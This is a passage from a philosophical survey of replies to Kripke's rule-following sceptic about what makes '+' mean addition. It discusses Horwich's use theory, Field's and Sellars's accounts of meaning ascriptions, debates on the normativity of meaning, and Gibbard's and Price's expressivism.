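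Horwich answers the sceptic with an example, which Vignolo discusses, of a foreign community that uses the undefined word "quus" exactly as we use "plus". The sceptic says that "quus" is nevertheless true of different numbers, beyond anyone's reach. Horwich asks how this could be so and sees only two possibilities. The community might have defined "quus" by means of a word like our "plus", but then the use of "quus" would be connected with that word in a way that the use of "plus" is not. Or they might be disposed to give deviant answers for very large numbers, but then their use would differ from ours. If neither is the case, "quus" means addition in their language.

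Alexander Miller objected in 2000 that a word without parts could still have the more complicated application. Vignolo replies that this assumes what Miller has to prove, because on Horwich's theory words with the same basic use have the same meaning, and therefore apply to the same things. He is right, but his reply takes the use theory as a premise, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that use is enough to determine what a word applies to.

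Boghossian considers what follows if anyone whose use fits addition for accessible numbers means addition. A person could then mean a quus-like function by an undefined sign only if her use differed from ours for accessible numbers. But the two functions agree for those numbers, so she would have to break the rules of the function she meant. That is absurd, so no human being could mean such a function by an undefined sign. Boghossian finds this consequence peculiar and asks what makes addition so special.

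The consequence is less damaging than it looks, because people can still mean quaddition by defining a word for it, as Kripke did. Horwich denies that an undefined sign can stand for a function regardless of what anyone could do with the sign. Unless it can, it is not strange that nobody could mean quaddition without defining a word for it.

Horwich also says that explanations must end somewhere, and may end with the fact that a certain use goes with a certain meaning. Boghossian accepts this in principle but thinks some claims of this kind are clearly wrong. He borrows Stephen Schiffer's example of a photographer who tells someone to stand "over there". It isn't credible that the photographer's words picked out a boundary exact to the last fraction of a millimetre, since nothing about him could have determined that boundary.

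The comparison is not quite fair to Horwich, because addition stands out from the quus-like functions as the only one with no cut-off, whereas none of the photographer's possible boundaries stands out from its neighbours. Horwich still needs a reason to think that having no cut-off makes a function a better candidate for what people mean. David Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates, and some philosophers use this idea to favour addition. Boghossian replies that we can't define "natural" as whatever gives the answer we want. The notion would have to come from some other problem, such as explaining similarity or laws of nature, and he doubts that it would extend to mathematical functions.

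The ideal law therefore picks out addition for people who already have a word for it and can compare Jones's use of '+' with their use of that word. This is enough to make "'+' means addition" true and to say what about Jones makes it true of him. But the law selects addition from all the functions that fit human behaviour only if the simplest law has a special claim, which Horwich has not shown independently. Kripke also wanted the meaning of '+' to guide Jones from the inside as well as to allow for his mistakes, and Lawson thinks that the paradox lasts because these demands come from two different ways of doing philosophy. Horwich's law can account for mistakes, such as answering 28 to 19 + 19, but it describes Jones from the outside. He can follow it without knowing that it exists, so it gives him nothing to cite when the sceptic asks why he should say 125.

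## Saying what a word means as translating or classifying it

Horwich's theory is about what gives '+' its meaning, whereas Hartry Field and Wilfrid Sellars asked what people tell one another with the sentence "'+' means addition". Each concluded that people use it to compare one expression with another. If so, the sentence can be true even though no special relation connects the sign with an arithmetical function.

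The odd grammar of these sentences gives the idea some support. Raimondi (2020), in *Against the Quotational Theory of Meaning Ascriptions*, considers the last word of "'Bruder' means brother". The speaker can't simply be mentioning the word, because what the German word means is not an English word. But he isn't using it in the normal way either, or "'Procrastinate' means to put things off" would say that a verb intends to put things off. The oddity is easier to see in "'Und' means and" than with "addition", because "addition" is a noun and looks like the name of something the sign stands for, while it is hard to think of anything that "and" could name. Field calls the last word an exemplar, a sample of a use, much as the second "the" in Wittgenstein's "Pronounce the word 'the'" is a sample of a sound.

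### Translating into one's own language

For many years Field defended a causal theory of reference, on which words stand for things because of causal links between them. Heck, in *Against Disquotation*, thinks Field became disillusioned with the attempt to explain content in physical terms. In "Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content" (1994), Field relied on the disquotational schema instead. On this view, calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it, so a speaker can apply "true" directly only to sentences he understands. If he doesn't understand Spanish, he needs an extended notion of truth for Spanish sentences, which counts a sentence as true if it translates into a sentence of his own that is true in the direct sense.

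Heck admits to not knowing enough set theory to understand a certain sentence about measurable cardinals. On Field's view, Heck can't understand the claim that the sentence is true either. This is awkward, because most people would think someone could understand that claim without understanding the sentence.

Field treats meaning in a similar way. When Jones says that somebody's word means *brother*, he is saying that its "meaning characteristics" are equivalent to those of his own word "brother". Raimondi explains that these characteristics include the inferences people make with the word and the conditions in the world that lead them to accept sentences containing it. The comparison has to be with the way Jones *actually* uses "brother". If English speakers had swapped "brother" with "sister", and German speakers had swapped "Bruder" with "Schwester", "brother" and "Bruder" would still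 have matched, but "Bruder" would have meant *sister*.

What we learn from "'+' means addition" therefore depends on whose sign it is about. If Jones says it about his own, he can hardly be wrong. Field (2017), in *Egocentric Content*, argues for his approach partly on the ground that it explains why almost nothing could refute a claim like "'dogs' as I use it means dogs". Jones's sentence is a little easier to refute, because he may have learned the sign and the word on different occasions and use them differently. But if he reads "68 + 57" aloud as "68 plus 57" and gives the same answer to both, he is unlikely to be wrong. On Field's account, a sceptic who suggests that Jones means quaddition is suggesting that Jones's '+' matches his own word "quus". It doesn't, because Jones answers 125 to "68 + 57" and 5 to "68 quus 57". The sceptic could reinterpret "plus" along with '+', but the two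 would still match.

Kripke's sceptic, however, began with what Jones meant in the past. Jones had a different idiolect last year, and he now has to translate it as he would anyone else's. He also has to translate Amélie, who grew up in France. She writes '+' as Jones does and reads it aloud as "plus", a word that in French can also mean "more". If Jones says that she means addition by the sign, he is saying that his own "plus" is a good translation of it, and here he could easily be mistaken. He has to check whether she answers "cent vingt-cinq" to 68 + 57, and whether she expects to find 125 apples when she combines a heap of 68 with a heap of 57.

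The grocer who uses quaddition sends the café owner 5 apples. If Jones translates the grocer's '+' as "plus", he will expect 125 apples and won't understand why the grocer thinks he has filled the order. "Quus" is the better translation, so it is false that the grocer means addition. But the grocer can say "'+' means addition" about his own sign as safely as Jones can about his, so the near-certainty that Field explains isn't specific to addition. The two aren't disagreeing, because Jones should also translate the grocer's "addition" as "quaddition".

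A stranger consequence of the direct notion of truth is that "2 + 3 = 5" would still have been true if people had used '+' to mean multiplication. On this notion, to call the sentence true is just to say that 2 and 3 make 5, and they would have made 5 however people used '+'. Field accepts this consequence, though most of us would say that the sentence would have been false. Heck notes that Field also considers using the extended notion to recover the ordinary verdict. Jones would then translate the sentence, as those people would have used it, into "2 × 3 = 5", which is false.

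### Whether a translation can be wrong

On Field's account, Jones is right about Amélie if "plus" is a good translation of her sign. But if a good translation is one that preserves meaning, Field's explanation of meaning is circular. Heck describes a solution from W. V. Quine, which is to judge translations by practical standards. A translation is good if it helps people understand the speaker and deal with her, and several translations may be equally good.

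In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has no dictionary or interpreter and hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The natural translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits everything the speaker says and does, provided that the linguist adjusts other translations, such as those of the words for "same" and "one". Quine concluded that no further fact makes one translation right and the other wrong, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation. Salis (2025), in *Model-Based Semantics*, infers from this that no meaning passes from speaker to translator, who is only making sense of what the speaker does. Quine let the linguist use only behaviour as evidence, whereas Kripke's sceptic also let Jones search his own mind.

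Many translations are still wrong by these practical standards. If Jones translates Amélie's '+' as "times", he will discover his mistake when she adds 2 and 3 and gets 5, not 6. The difficult cases are those where two translations work equally well for everything anyone says or does. Field expects this to happen between communities with very different theories. The eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, for example, called the gas he had collected "dephlogisticated air". A historian who translates this as "oxygen" makes most of Priestley's laboratory reports true. Another historian might prefer "air without phlogiston", which captures Priestley's theory but describes the gas as having lost a substance that never existed. It isn't obvious that either historian has missed a fact about Priestley.

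For '+', the difficult rival is one of Boghossian's quus-like functions, which differs from addition only past a cut-off beyond anyone's reach. Jones could translate Amélie's sign with a word for that function and never run into trouble. He has a good practical reason to prefer "plus", since he already has the word and the alternative needs a definition with an arbitrary cut-off. For Field, that seems enough to make it true that Amélie means addition. A sceptic will object that Jones's convenience can't settle what Amélie means. Field can reply that he never claimed to find anything in her that settled it. This reply is consistent, but it makes what she means depend partly on the vocabulary of whoever is asking, which not everyone will accept.

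Stephen Schiffer has a different complaint. People constantly explain behaviour by what words mean. A grocer packs 125 apples because of what the order means, and Schiffer thinks deflationists have given no reason to distrust this explanation and no workable replacement for it. Posłajko (2017), in *Semantic Deflationism, Public Language Meaning and Contextual Standards of Correctness*, tries to answer this complaint, but defends only deflationism about public languages. Whether a grocer uses a public word correctly depends on standards outside him, just as whether a child is the right height for a theme-park ride depends on the park's rules as well as on the child. Posłajko concludes that public meaning plays no important part in causing what people do. That is plausible for the grocer, whose packing depends on the state he is in when he reads the order. Field can also keep much of Schiffer's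 explanation, because the meaning characteristics of '+' include the grocer's own inferences with it, which help to explain what he packs.

Heck's objection is harder for Field to answer. Very few sentences outside mathematics are true or false regardless of who says them and where. "Everyone is on the bus" may be about a school class or a football team. Suppose the grocer points at a crate and says "That makes 125." Jones can't report this by repeating the words, because his own "that" might pick out another crate. He has to choose words that pick out the crate the grocer was talking about. But it is hard to explain why those words are right without mentioning what the grocer's "that" referred to, which brings back a relation between words and things. Heck's *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* argues that the problem is one of principle and that translation can't replace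 semantics. Field's account looks better than it is when the example is arithmetic, because "68 + 57 = 125" is one of the few sentences for which the problem hardly arises.

### Classifying a word by its job

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as functional classification*, also treats the last word of a meaning ascription as a sample, but as a sample of a job. He used a special kind of quotation mark, the dot quote, to say this. With ordinary quotation marks, we form the name of an English word, "and". With dots, we form a common noun, •and•, which applies to any expression in any language that does the job "and" does in ours. "'Und' means and" then amounts to:

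"Und"s, in German, are •and•s.

"Means" works here like "are" in "These bits of ivory are pawns." A pawn can be made of ivory or plastic, or it can be a button that replaces a lost piece. It is a pawn because of how the players move it, and nobody thinks it must also be related to some further object, the Pawn. Likewise, "und" is an •and• because of how Germans use it. They use it as English speakers use "and" even in arithmetic, saying "zwei und zwei" for "two and two".

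Janović and Babič describe three kinds of transition that make up a word's job. The middle column gives their examples, and the right-hand column applies the idea to '+'.

| Transition | Example | With '+' |
|---|---|---|
| From perception to words | Seeing a cable car and saying "cable car" | Seeing 2 apples go into a bowl that holds 3 and saying "3 + 2" |
| From words to words | Going from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet" | Going from "68 + 57 = 125" to "125 − 57 = 68" |
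| From words to action | Hearing "Beware, cable car!" and stepping off the tracks | Reading "68 + 57" on an order and packing 125 apples |

Strictly speaking, Sellars called only the second kind a move in the language. The sight of a cable car prompts a remark, but the speaker doesn't use it as a premise.

To say that '+' means addition is then to classify '+' as a •plus•. The sample has to be "plus" because "68 addition 57" isn't English. Amélie's sign is a •plus•, since she makes all these transitions with it. The quadding grocer's sign is a •quus•, because he packs 5 apples when he reads "68 + 57". When Jones classifies his own '+', he is nearly as safe from error as he was on Field's account, because he compares it with one of his own words.

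The two accounts differ over what makes a sentence about a word's meaning true. For Field, it is a match between regularities in what two speakers infer and accept, judged by the translator's needs. For Sellars, it is the word's job, which consists in rules that speakers hold one another to. Someone who concludes from "It has been raining" that the streets are dry has broken one of these rules. Suppose that most people in a village forget to carry when they add but accept correction from the few who remember. A Sellarsian can simply say that their sign is a •plus•, because that is the job they hold each other to. Field has to weigh their wrong answers against their willingness to correct them, and ask which translation would be more useful.

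Sellars saw that learning a language can't always begin with learning its rules, since the learner would need another language in which to state them. He answered that older speakers first train a child, rewarding and correcting her until she goes from one pattern of words to another as they do. Only later can she state the rule and criticise people for breaking it. This stops the regress, but Kripke's sceptic can still suggest that the child has picked up a quus-like pattern, or that her teachers were enforcing one. Sellars could reply that the child's sign and her teachers' word would match in either case, so "'+' is a •plus•" would still be true. But then the match would be between habits rather than rules, which would bring his account much closer to Field's than he wanted.

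Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars tried to explain meaning without explaining how people communicate. Gauker thinks we don't need an analysis of meaning, and need at most an account of the role that talk of meaning plays in conversation. The objection is partly right. Each transition in the table is made by one person, and none of them explains how the café owner communicates her order to the grocer. People also normally classify a word for someone else who doesn't know what it means.

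### What a listener learns

G. E. Moore raised a problem about such listeners in his 1933–34 lectures at Cambridge. If someone who says that "Bruder" means brother is saying only that "Bruder" and "brother" have the same meaning, they could say it without knowing what "brother" means. Raimondi develops the point with the example of Pablo, who speaks only Spanish. Pablo could learn that "Bruder" means the same as the English word "brother" and still not know what "Bruder" means. Yet on Field's account, Pablo would seem to know that "Bruder" means brother.

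Field replies that we don't report such knowledge word for word. When we say that Pablo knows that "Bruder" means brother, we mean that he matches it with a word he understands, in his case "hermano". Field compares this to a witness who points to his own head to show the Warren Commission where the bullet hit President Kennedy. Someone giving a literal account of the testimony later would point to *her* own head. Raimondi objects that Field never defines this "quasi-translation", and that so loose a notion might wrongly let us say that an Italian who agrees that Hesperus is shining believes that Phosphorus is shining, even if she doesn't know that both are names for Venus.

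The lack of a definition doesn't seem to refute Field's account, because people do report testimony and beliefs in roughly the way he describes. But his reply only helps listeners who already have their own word for the thing. Suppose a teacher tells Nina, who can't add and has never heard the word "addition", that '+' means addition. On Field's account, she learns that two expressions go together. This may be useful once she learns what addition is, but she doesn't yet know what '+' means.

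On Sellars's account, Nina learns at best that the sign belongs to some class or other, because she would have to know how to use "plus" to know which job makes something a •plus•. She is like someone who has never played chess and is told that the piece Germans call a *Springer* is a knight, whereas a chess player would learn from this how the piece moves. Sellars's account fits Moore's point better than Field's does, because a person can understand ordinary quotation marks without understanding the word inside them, but can't do the same with dots.

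Dots also help with another of Raimondi's cases. Tim has only seen the spelling "archaeology" and Sam has only seen "archeology", and both find out from dictionaries what the German word "Archäologie" means. They seem to have learned the same thing. But if a meaning ascription is about a quoted English word, Tim has learned something about one spelling and Sam about the other. For Sellars, they have learned the same thing, because both spellings have the same function.

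### Meanings in the theorist's model

Field and Sellars each offer an account of what meaning ascriptions do. Salis thinks theorists should stop asking what meaning consists in, because the properties they propose are in their models and not in the world. He starts from the disagreement among theories of meaning. Some explain a sentence by the conditions under which it would be true, and others by its inferences, such as those from "X is a dog" to "X is a mammal" and "X barks". Both kinds are formally respectable, but they start from incompatible ideas, and nobody has refuted either.

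Salis borrows an argument from Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of science. Physicists have treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a set of particles in separate shells for others. Both models make good predictions, but they can't both be literally true, so good predictions don't prove that a model is literally true. Salis thinks the same holds for theories of meaning. Jones may say that '+' stands for a function when he is writing a program to check sums, and describe it by its inferences when he is teaching a child, but he doesn't learn from either description what the meaning of '+' really consists in.

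Salis considers six ways of understanding this proposal, including that meanings are fictions and that there are no meanings. He prefers to see meanings as tools for particular purposes, and counts Sellars's approach as one version of this view. A rival translation of '+' that fits everything people do would not worry him, since he expects the same behaviour to have several models.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore held that any theory of meaning must respect compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Compositionality would explain how people understand "68 + 57" the first time they see it, and it suggests that the parts really have meanings. Salis answers that compositional rules may themselves be part of a model, and that Robert Brandom has built a workable semantics that doesn't use them in the usual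 way. He leaves open whether his view conflicts with compositionality or reinterprets it. His answer shows that theorists can describe people's ability to understand new expressions in more than one way, but people would have that ability whichever description theorists chose.

The comparison with physics is also too weak to support Salis's argument. Atomic nuclei exist and have properties that both models get partly right. When two models of something conflict, at least one is inaccurate, but there may still be facts for them to get right. Salis replies to a similar worry about astronomy that realism is less needed for language because many philosophers are sceptical about meaning, but their scepticism isn't evidence that they are right.

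It is also hard to say what the models are models of. Salis insists that he isn't denying the data. He says that in everyday life speakers mean what they say, at face value, and take other people to do the same. But if Jones means something by '+' before any theorist studies him, we can ask whether he means addition or quaddition without mentioning a model. Salis could say that "Jones means addition" is true only at face value. He would then have to explain what it is for such a sentence to be true at face value, which is what Field and Sellars were trying to do.

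## Saying what a word means as endorsing a norm for its use

Suppose a pupil answers 6 to "2 + 3" and his teacher says "'+' means addition." On Field's view she has compared two expressions, and on Sellars's she has classified one, but she has also told the pupil to do something different next time. Some philosophers think giving this kind of instruction is the main point of such sentences. They start from Kripke's objection to dispositional theories that the relation between what Jones means by '+' and his future answers is "normative, not descriptive". If Jones means addition, then he *should* answer 125 to 68 + 57, whether or not he will.

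### Whether meaning implies an ought

Kripke's remark is weaker than it looks. In the full passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rule-following quotes, he puts a condition on the claim that Jones should answer 125: "if I intend to accord with my past meaning of '+'". Conditional oughts like this are ordinary. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train should leave home by eight, but that doesn't make the timetable normative. A stronger reading would require an ought that applies to Jones whatever he intends, just because of what his sign means.

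Boghossian argued for one in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls his reasoning the simple argument. Applied to '+', it goes like this:

1. If Jones means addition by '+', then "125" is a correct answer to "68 + 57" and "5" is not.
2. To call an answer correct is to say that people ought to give it.
3. So if Jones means addition by '+', he ought to answer "125" and not "5".

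Hardly anyone disputes line 1. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject line 2, because "correct" can also be used just to classify answers as true or false. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer by telling him that 68 + 57 is 135 does wrong by being dishonest, but he doesn't misuse '+', since the trick works only if both of them mean addition by it.

Defenders of line 2 borrow a distinction from Gideon Rosen. Playing the notes of the *Moonlight* Sonata makes a pianist's performance correct, but calling the performance correct says something further about it. Perhaps truth likewise makes an answer correct, and correctness itself is normative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this shows at most that words could have a normative notion of correctness, not that line 1 contains it. We also seem able to accept line 1 without any view about what Jones ought to do.

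Anandi Hattiangadi raised a different difficulty, that the ought in line 3 is hard even to state as a general rule. The table shows three attempts.

| If Jones means addition by '+', then | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| he ought to give an answer if and only if it is the sum | He would have to answer infinitely many questions, which nobody can do |
| he ought to give an answer only if it is the sum | It follows that he has no duty to answer 5, but not that he has a duty to avoid it |
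| he may give an answer if and only if it is the sum | It forbids 5 but never requires 125 |

Daniel Whiting favours the last version. In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, he complains that even people who think meaning is normative disagree about what the claim amounts to. On his own view, a word's meaning permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can outweigh either. So a father who says "68 + 57 is 5" to make his daughter laugh breaks an obligation, but the joke excuses him. This view is consistent, but the father doesn't seem to have done anything that needs excusing, and it is hard to say what the extra obligation explains.

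Boghossian himself gave up the simple argument in a 2005 paper. He came to think that a word's being true of some things and not others puts nobody under an obligation, and that norms for belief are a better place to look for the ought. Hill (2013), in *Meaning and Normativity*, makes a closely related point, which we can apply to Amélie, the French speaker:

1. Amélie's sentence "68 + 57 = 125" means that 68 plus 57 is 125.
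2. If a person has undefeated evidence for something, she ought to believe it.
3. If she ought to believe something, she ought to accept a sentence of her language that means it.
4. So if Amélie has undefeated evidence that 68 plus 57 is 125, she ought to accept "68 + 57 = 125".

The "ought" comes from lines 2 and 3. Line 2 has nothing to do with meaning, and line 3 only requires Amélie's words to match her beliefs. Hill adds that we become less sure of such conclusions when a belief would do harm, for instance by making a father doubt that his daughter is innocent of a serious crime. The sentence's meaning is just as clear in that case, so our doubt must be about line 2.

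The sentence "'+' means addition" therefore seems to imply that 125 is the true answer and 5 a false one. Jones ought to answer 125 only if some further norm applies, such as a norm of belief or honesty. But this doesn't settle what people are doing when they tell one another what a word means, usually while teaching, correcting or arguing.

### Proposals about use

In *The Grammar of Meaning* (1997), Mark Lance and John O'Leary-Hawthorne treat statements about what a word means as proposals about how to use it. This view fits the teacher's remark and many public disputes about words. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Astronomers on both sides knew how big Pluto was and how people had used the word until then, but they still disagreed about how it should be used.

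This view fits less well with reports about words that nobody plans to use. A historian who says that the Latin word "et" means *and* isn't recommending that anyone speak Latin. The best reply is that she is recommending how to interpret the word when we read it. That brings the view close to Field's, except that Field takes her to be reporting that two words match, while on this view she recommends treating them alike. The same reply applies to someone who explains what an insult means but would never use it.

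A harder problem comes from sentences in which nobody proposes anything. Ling can add, but she has never seen the sign '+' and has no idea what it means. She can still accept line 2 of this argument:

1. '+' means addition.
2. If '+' means addition, then 5 is the wrong answer to "68 + 57".
3. So 5 is the wrong answer to "68 + 57".

The argument is obviously valid, and it can be valid only if "'+' means addition" has the same meaning in its first two lines. If it is a proposal in line 1 and something else in line 2, the argument equivocates, like inferring that Jones's savings are muddy because he keeps them in a bank and banks are muddy. Peter Geach raised this objection in the 1960s against theories on which moral sentences do something other than describe. He credited the point to Frege, so philosophers call the objection the Frege–Geach problem. The objection doesn't depend on whether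 meaning is normative, since "wrong" in line 2 may simply mean *false*.

Ordinary proposals can't follow "if", as "Let's write a fugue" showed. A defender of the proposal view could say that by accepting line 2, Ling commits herself to treating 5 as wrong if she adopts the proposal. She can make this commitment without adopting the proposal, but she breaks it if she later accepts line 1 and rejects line 3. This explanation works for line 2 but works badly for "Either '+' means addition or I have the wrong textbook", because rejecting a proposal gives her no reason to believe anything about a textbook. Its defenders need to explain how proposals combine with ordinary beliefs.

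### Plans for accepting sentences

Allan Gibbard has tried to give one. He is an expressivist about oughts, meaning he explains a sentence about what people ought to do by the state of mind it expresses, which he takes to be something like a plan. To judge that one ought to have a picnic tomorrow if the weather is good is, roughly, to plan to have one if it is. People can also plan for situations they will never be in. Someone who thinks Caesar ought to have turned back at the Rubicon plans to turn back if in Caesar's position.

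Gibbard applied this to meaning in his book *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), which Hill was reviewing. Hill distinguishes two claims in it. The weak one is that statements about meaning imply oughts, and Hill's argument about evidence is directed at this. According to the strong one, the concept of an ought is part of the concept of meaning, so that to ask what a word means is to ask how to use it. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, describes the plans involved with a French speaker called Pierre. If Jones believes that Amélie means addition by '+', his plans are of two kinds:

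- He imagines that he is about to become Amélie, and he plans in his own words what to believe when he does, for instance that 68 plus 57 is 125.
- He imagines that he already is Amélie, with all her habits of accepting and rejecting sentences, and he plans which of *her* sentences to accept, for instance "68 + 57 = 125".

He believes that her "+" means addition if the plans match in the right way, with her "+" in place of his "plus". He plans to accept "68 + 57 = 5" for the case of being the quadding grocer, and this matches his own "68 quus 57 is 5".

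Mistakes are easier to explain on this account than on a dispositional one. Ruth, who never carries when she adds, is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19, but that needn't be the answer she ought to accept. Her habits still bear on what she ought to accept, as rain bears on whether one ought to take an umbrella. Gibbard thinks Horwich may be roughly right about which habits give words their meanings, but disagrees with him about what the word "means" means.

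Gibbard also has to separate meaning from evidence, since whether to accept a sentence usually depends on both. He does this with what philosophers call a Carnap sentence, after Rudolf Carnap. We reject Priestley's theory of phlogiston, but anyone who understands the word can accept "If anything does what the theory says phlogiston does, then phlogiston does." This sentence captures what the word means without implying that the theory is true. Roughly, a word someone uses means *phlogiston* if she ought to accept the matching Carnap sentence whatever the evidence. Hill objects that, according to Quine and his followers, evidence could make it right to give up any sentence, even a law of logic. If they are right, there are no sentences we ought to accept whatever the evidence, and on Gibbard's theory most of our words would mean nothing.

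Gibbard's main evidence for the strong claim is that the facts often don't settle questions about meaning. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity satisfies both principles. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a mass of 1 kilogram at rest has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Relativistic mass satisfies the principle about momentum, and rest mass satisfies the one about speed. People who know everything Newtonian physicists said and did can still disagree about which quantity they meant. Gibbard concludes that such people disagree about which sentences those physicists ought to have accepted if they had known Einstein's evidence.

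Hill replies that our ordinary concept of reference may be too vague to settle the question. Field, who devised the example in 1973, thought the facts settled it by showing that Newton's word referred ambiguously to both quantities. Hill is somewhat inclined to agree. The example shows that people can keep arguing about a word after they agree on how speakers used it. But it doesn't establish that every meaning ascription expresses a plan, since we can find out that Jones means addition by '+' without weighing one part of his practice against another.

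Gibbard's view handles Ling's sentences better than the proposal view does, because on his view a belief about what to do can also be a restriction on which states of mind to combine. When Ling accepts "If '+' means addition, then 5 is the wrong answer", she rules out combining a plan to use '+' as she uses "plus" with accepting 5 as the answer. She can rule out this combination before she has either plan. The sentence about the textbook can be explained in the same way, since she can rule out rejecting the plan for '+' while believing that she has the right book.

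Gibbard still has to explain why it is a mistake in logic to accept the first two lines of the argument and reject the third. He says a word means *if* only when one ought not to accept a conditional and its first part while rejecting its second. So he explains validity in terms of what one ought to accept or reject, and explains "ought" in terms of plans. Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023), in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, similarly recommend that expressivists about morality stop trying to explain directly what it is for two moral sentences to be inconsistent, and instead explain what it is to *think* that they are. This suits Gibbard, for whom thinking that two sentences are inconsistent is itself a state of planning. He can add that the sentences really are inconsistent, but saying so expresses the same state of mind again. His account therefore won't satisfy critics who wanted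 an explanation of validity independent of anyone's plans.

### What makes a plan a plan to add

Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, takes Gibbard's account to imply that the right kind of plan creates a norm, so Jones ought to carry on with plus and not quus. Kripke's sceptic can ask which kind of plan Jones has, just as he asked which policy Aroha was following when she accepted people as adders. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this challenge, nothing Glenn has done so far settles whether it will always be correct for him to say "Let's write a fugue!" when he plans to write a fugue, or whether after some distant date he would have to be planning to write a novel instead.

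Hattiangadi turned this into an objection to Gibbard in 2018. She distinguishes a straight explanation of a sentence, which says what state of affairs would make it true, from an oblique one, which says what state of mind it expresses. An expressivist about morality might say that "Stealing is wrong" expresses a plan not to steal, and leave others to explain what makes that a plan about *stealing*. An expressivist about meaning can't, because what a plan is about is part of what he has to explain. If he explains it obliquely, he needs further plans, and those plans must be about something too. If he explains it straight, he seems to accept the facts about content that expressivism was meant to do without.

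Gibbard replied in the same year with a comparison to ethics. Suppose that being good consists in being pleasurable. The property then has a straight explanation, since psychologists can study pleasure as a natural phenomenon. But the claim that being good consists in being pleasurable is still an ethical claim, and an expressivist will explain it obliquely, as Ayer did when he treated such claims as cheers. Similarly, meaning addition may consist in some natural property, perhaps one like Horwich's law, but the claim that it consists in that property is normative and expresses a plan.

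This answers the charge of incoherence. Gibbard doesn't deny that something about Jones makes his plan a plan to add, and he can describe it in as much natural detail as Horwich does. But his account is circular. To understand his claims about meaning, we have to know which plan he is expressing, and he can tell us only by making another claim about meaning. Gibbard admitted this in 2009 and thought the circle might be harmless. It probably is for people who already know what they are planning, but the theory gives them no answer to the sceptic.

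The reply is limited when it comes to numbers too large for anyone to reach. Horwich needed a reason to think that the simplest law is the one that fixes meaning. Gibbard seems not to need one, since he can say that he plans to treat Amélie's sign as having no cut-off and invite us to do the same. But the sceptic can suggest that the plan itself has a cut-off, and Gibbard is no better placed than Horwich to show that it doesn't.

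### Expressivism about every sentence

Gibbard's difficulties come partly from explaining talk of meaning and morality by plans while holding that words for natural things connect more directly with the world. Huw Price drops this contrast and is an expressivist about everything. Willems (2022), in *Does Metaphysical Deflationism Require Global Expressivism?*, defines this global expressivism as the view that we can't explain the link between any expression and its subject matter by a substantial relation. This view covers "dog" as much as "good" or "means".

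Price arrived at his position partly through an argument with Horwich. In *What should a deflationist about truth say about meaning?* (1997), he says Horwich aims to use deflationism about truth to remove the apparent obstacles to a use theory of meaning. Horwich went on to look for the property that constitutes a word's meaning, but a global expressivist need only ask Price's anthropological question about what people do with talk of meaning.

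Price accepts that words can be connected to their surroundings, but he separates two things that philosophers have called representation. A fuel gauge represents the petrol in a tank because its needle goes down as the petrol does. Price calls this e-representation, with "e" for environment. A sentence can also represent something in the sense that people assert it, deny it, and use it in reasoning, which he calls i-representation, with "i" for inference. "That's a dog" does both, since people tend to say it when a dog is nearby and also draw conclusions from it. "68 + 57 = 125" has a large role in reasoning, but the speaker's surroundings contain nothing for it to track.

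The distinction is useful for meaning ascriptions. "Jones means addition by '+'" has a role in reasoning, because people infer from it that Jones will charge them the right amount. It also tracks Jones's answers, since people would stop saying it if he began answering 5. But he has given only finitely many answers, and the statement applies to every pair of numbers. If we expect both kinds of representation to have the same object, we will look among Jones's answers for a fact that fixes infinitely many cases, and Kripke's sceptic will show that they contain no such fact.

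Gibbard claims that for naturalistic vocabulary, which includes ordinary descriptive words but not ethical ones, to denote something just is to track it. In *Gibbard on Quasi-realism and Global Expressivism*, Price (2023) finds the argument for this unconvincing and out of keeping with Gibbard's own standards as an expressivist. The objection has some force, because Gibbard would usually ask what people do when they say that "dog" denotes dogs, rather than begin by naming a relation that the word "denotes" stands for.

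Global expressivism also changes the Frege–Geach problem. The problem looked serious because descriptive sentences seemed to fit easily into conditionals, while proposals and plans did not. If no sentence gets its meaning from a substantial relation to a fact, then "'+' means addition" is no harder to explain after "if" than "Snow is white". Whether the sentence stands alone or follows "if", its meaning is its role in reasoning, which includes the step from the first two lines of Ling's argument to the third. Price still has to explain how the role of a whole sentence depends on the roles of its parts, but he has to do so for every sentence, not just for sentences about meaning.

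### Whether both sides can be without fault

Each of these accounts lets people call "'+' means addition" true. On the proposal view, someone who calls it true backs the proposal. On Gibbard's view, that person shares the plan, and Gibbard says there is a "quasi-fact" about what a word means. For Price, the sentence is true in the only sense in which any sentence is. Willems stresses that this kind of deflationist, unlike the early expressivists, thinks people say real truths when they use the words whose metaphysics he deflates.

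It is less clear what to say when two people disagree. Price argued in 1998 that an assertion can be incorrect in three ways: the speaker may not believe it, she may lack adequate grounds for it, or it may not be so. He imagined a community that criticises speakers only for insincerity and lack of grounds. He said its members could use "true" exactly as deflationists describe but would not have our concept of truth, because they would never call a sincere and well-supported assertion incorrect merely for not being so.

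*Deflationism and the Normativity of Truth* (1998) defends deflationism by separating truth from correct assertion. "I am not asserting anything" is true of somebody who keeps quiet, but it would be incorrect for her to say it. "I am asserting something" is false while she is quiet, but she can correctly say it because saying it makes it true. Some statements about meaning also become true by being made. An author who writes "In this book, '+' means multiplication" makes it so by writing it, and the astronomers did much the same for "planet" by voting. The proposal view describes these cases well. Before the vote, two astronomers could back different definitions without either saying anything false about how people used the word, although one definition might have served astronomy better.

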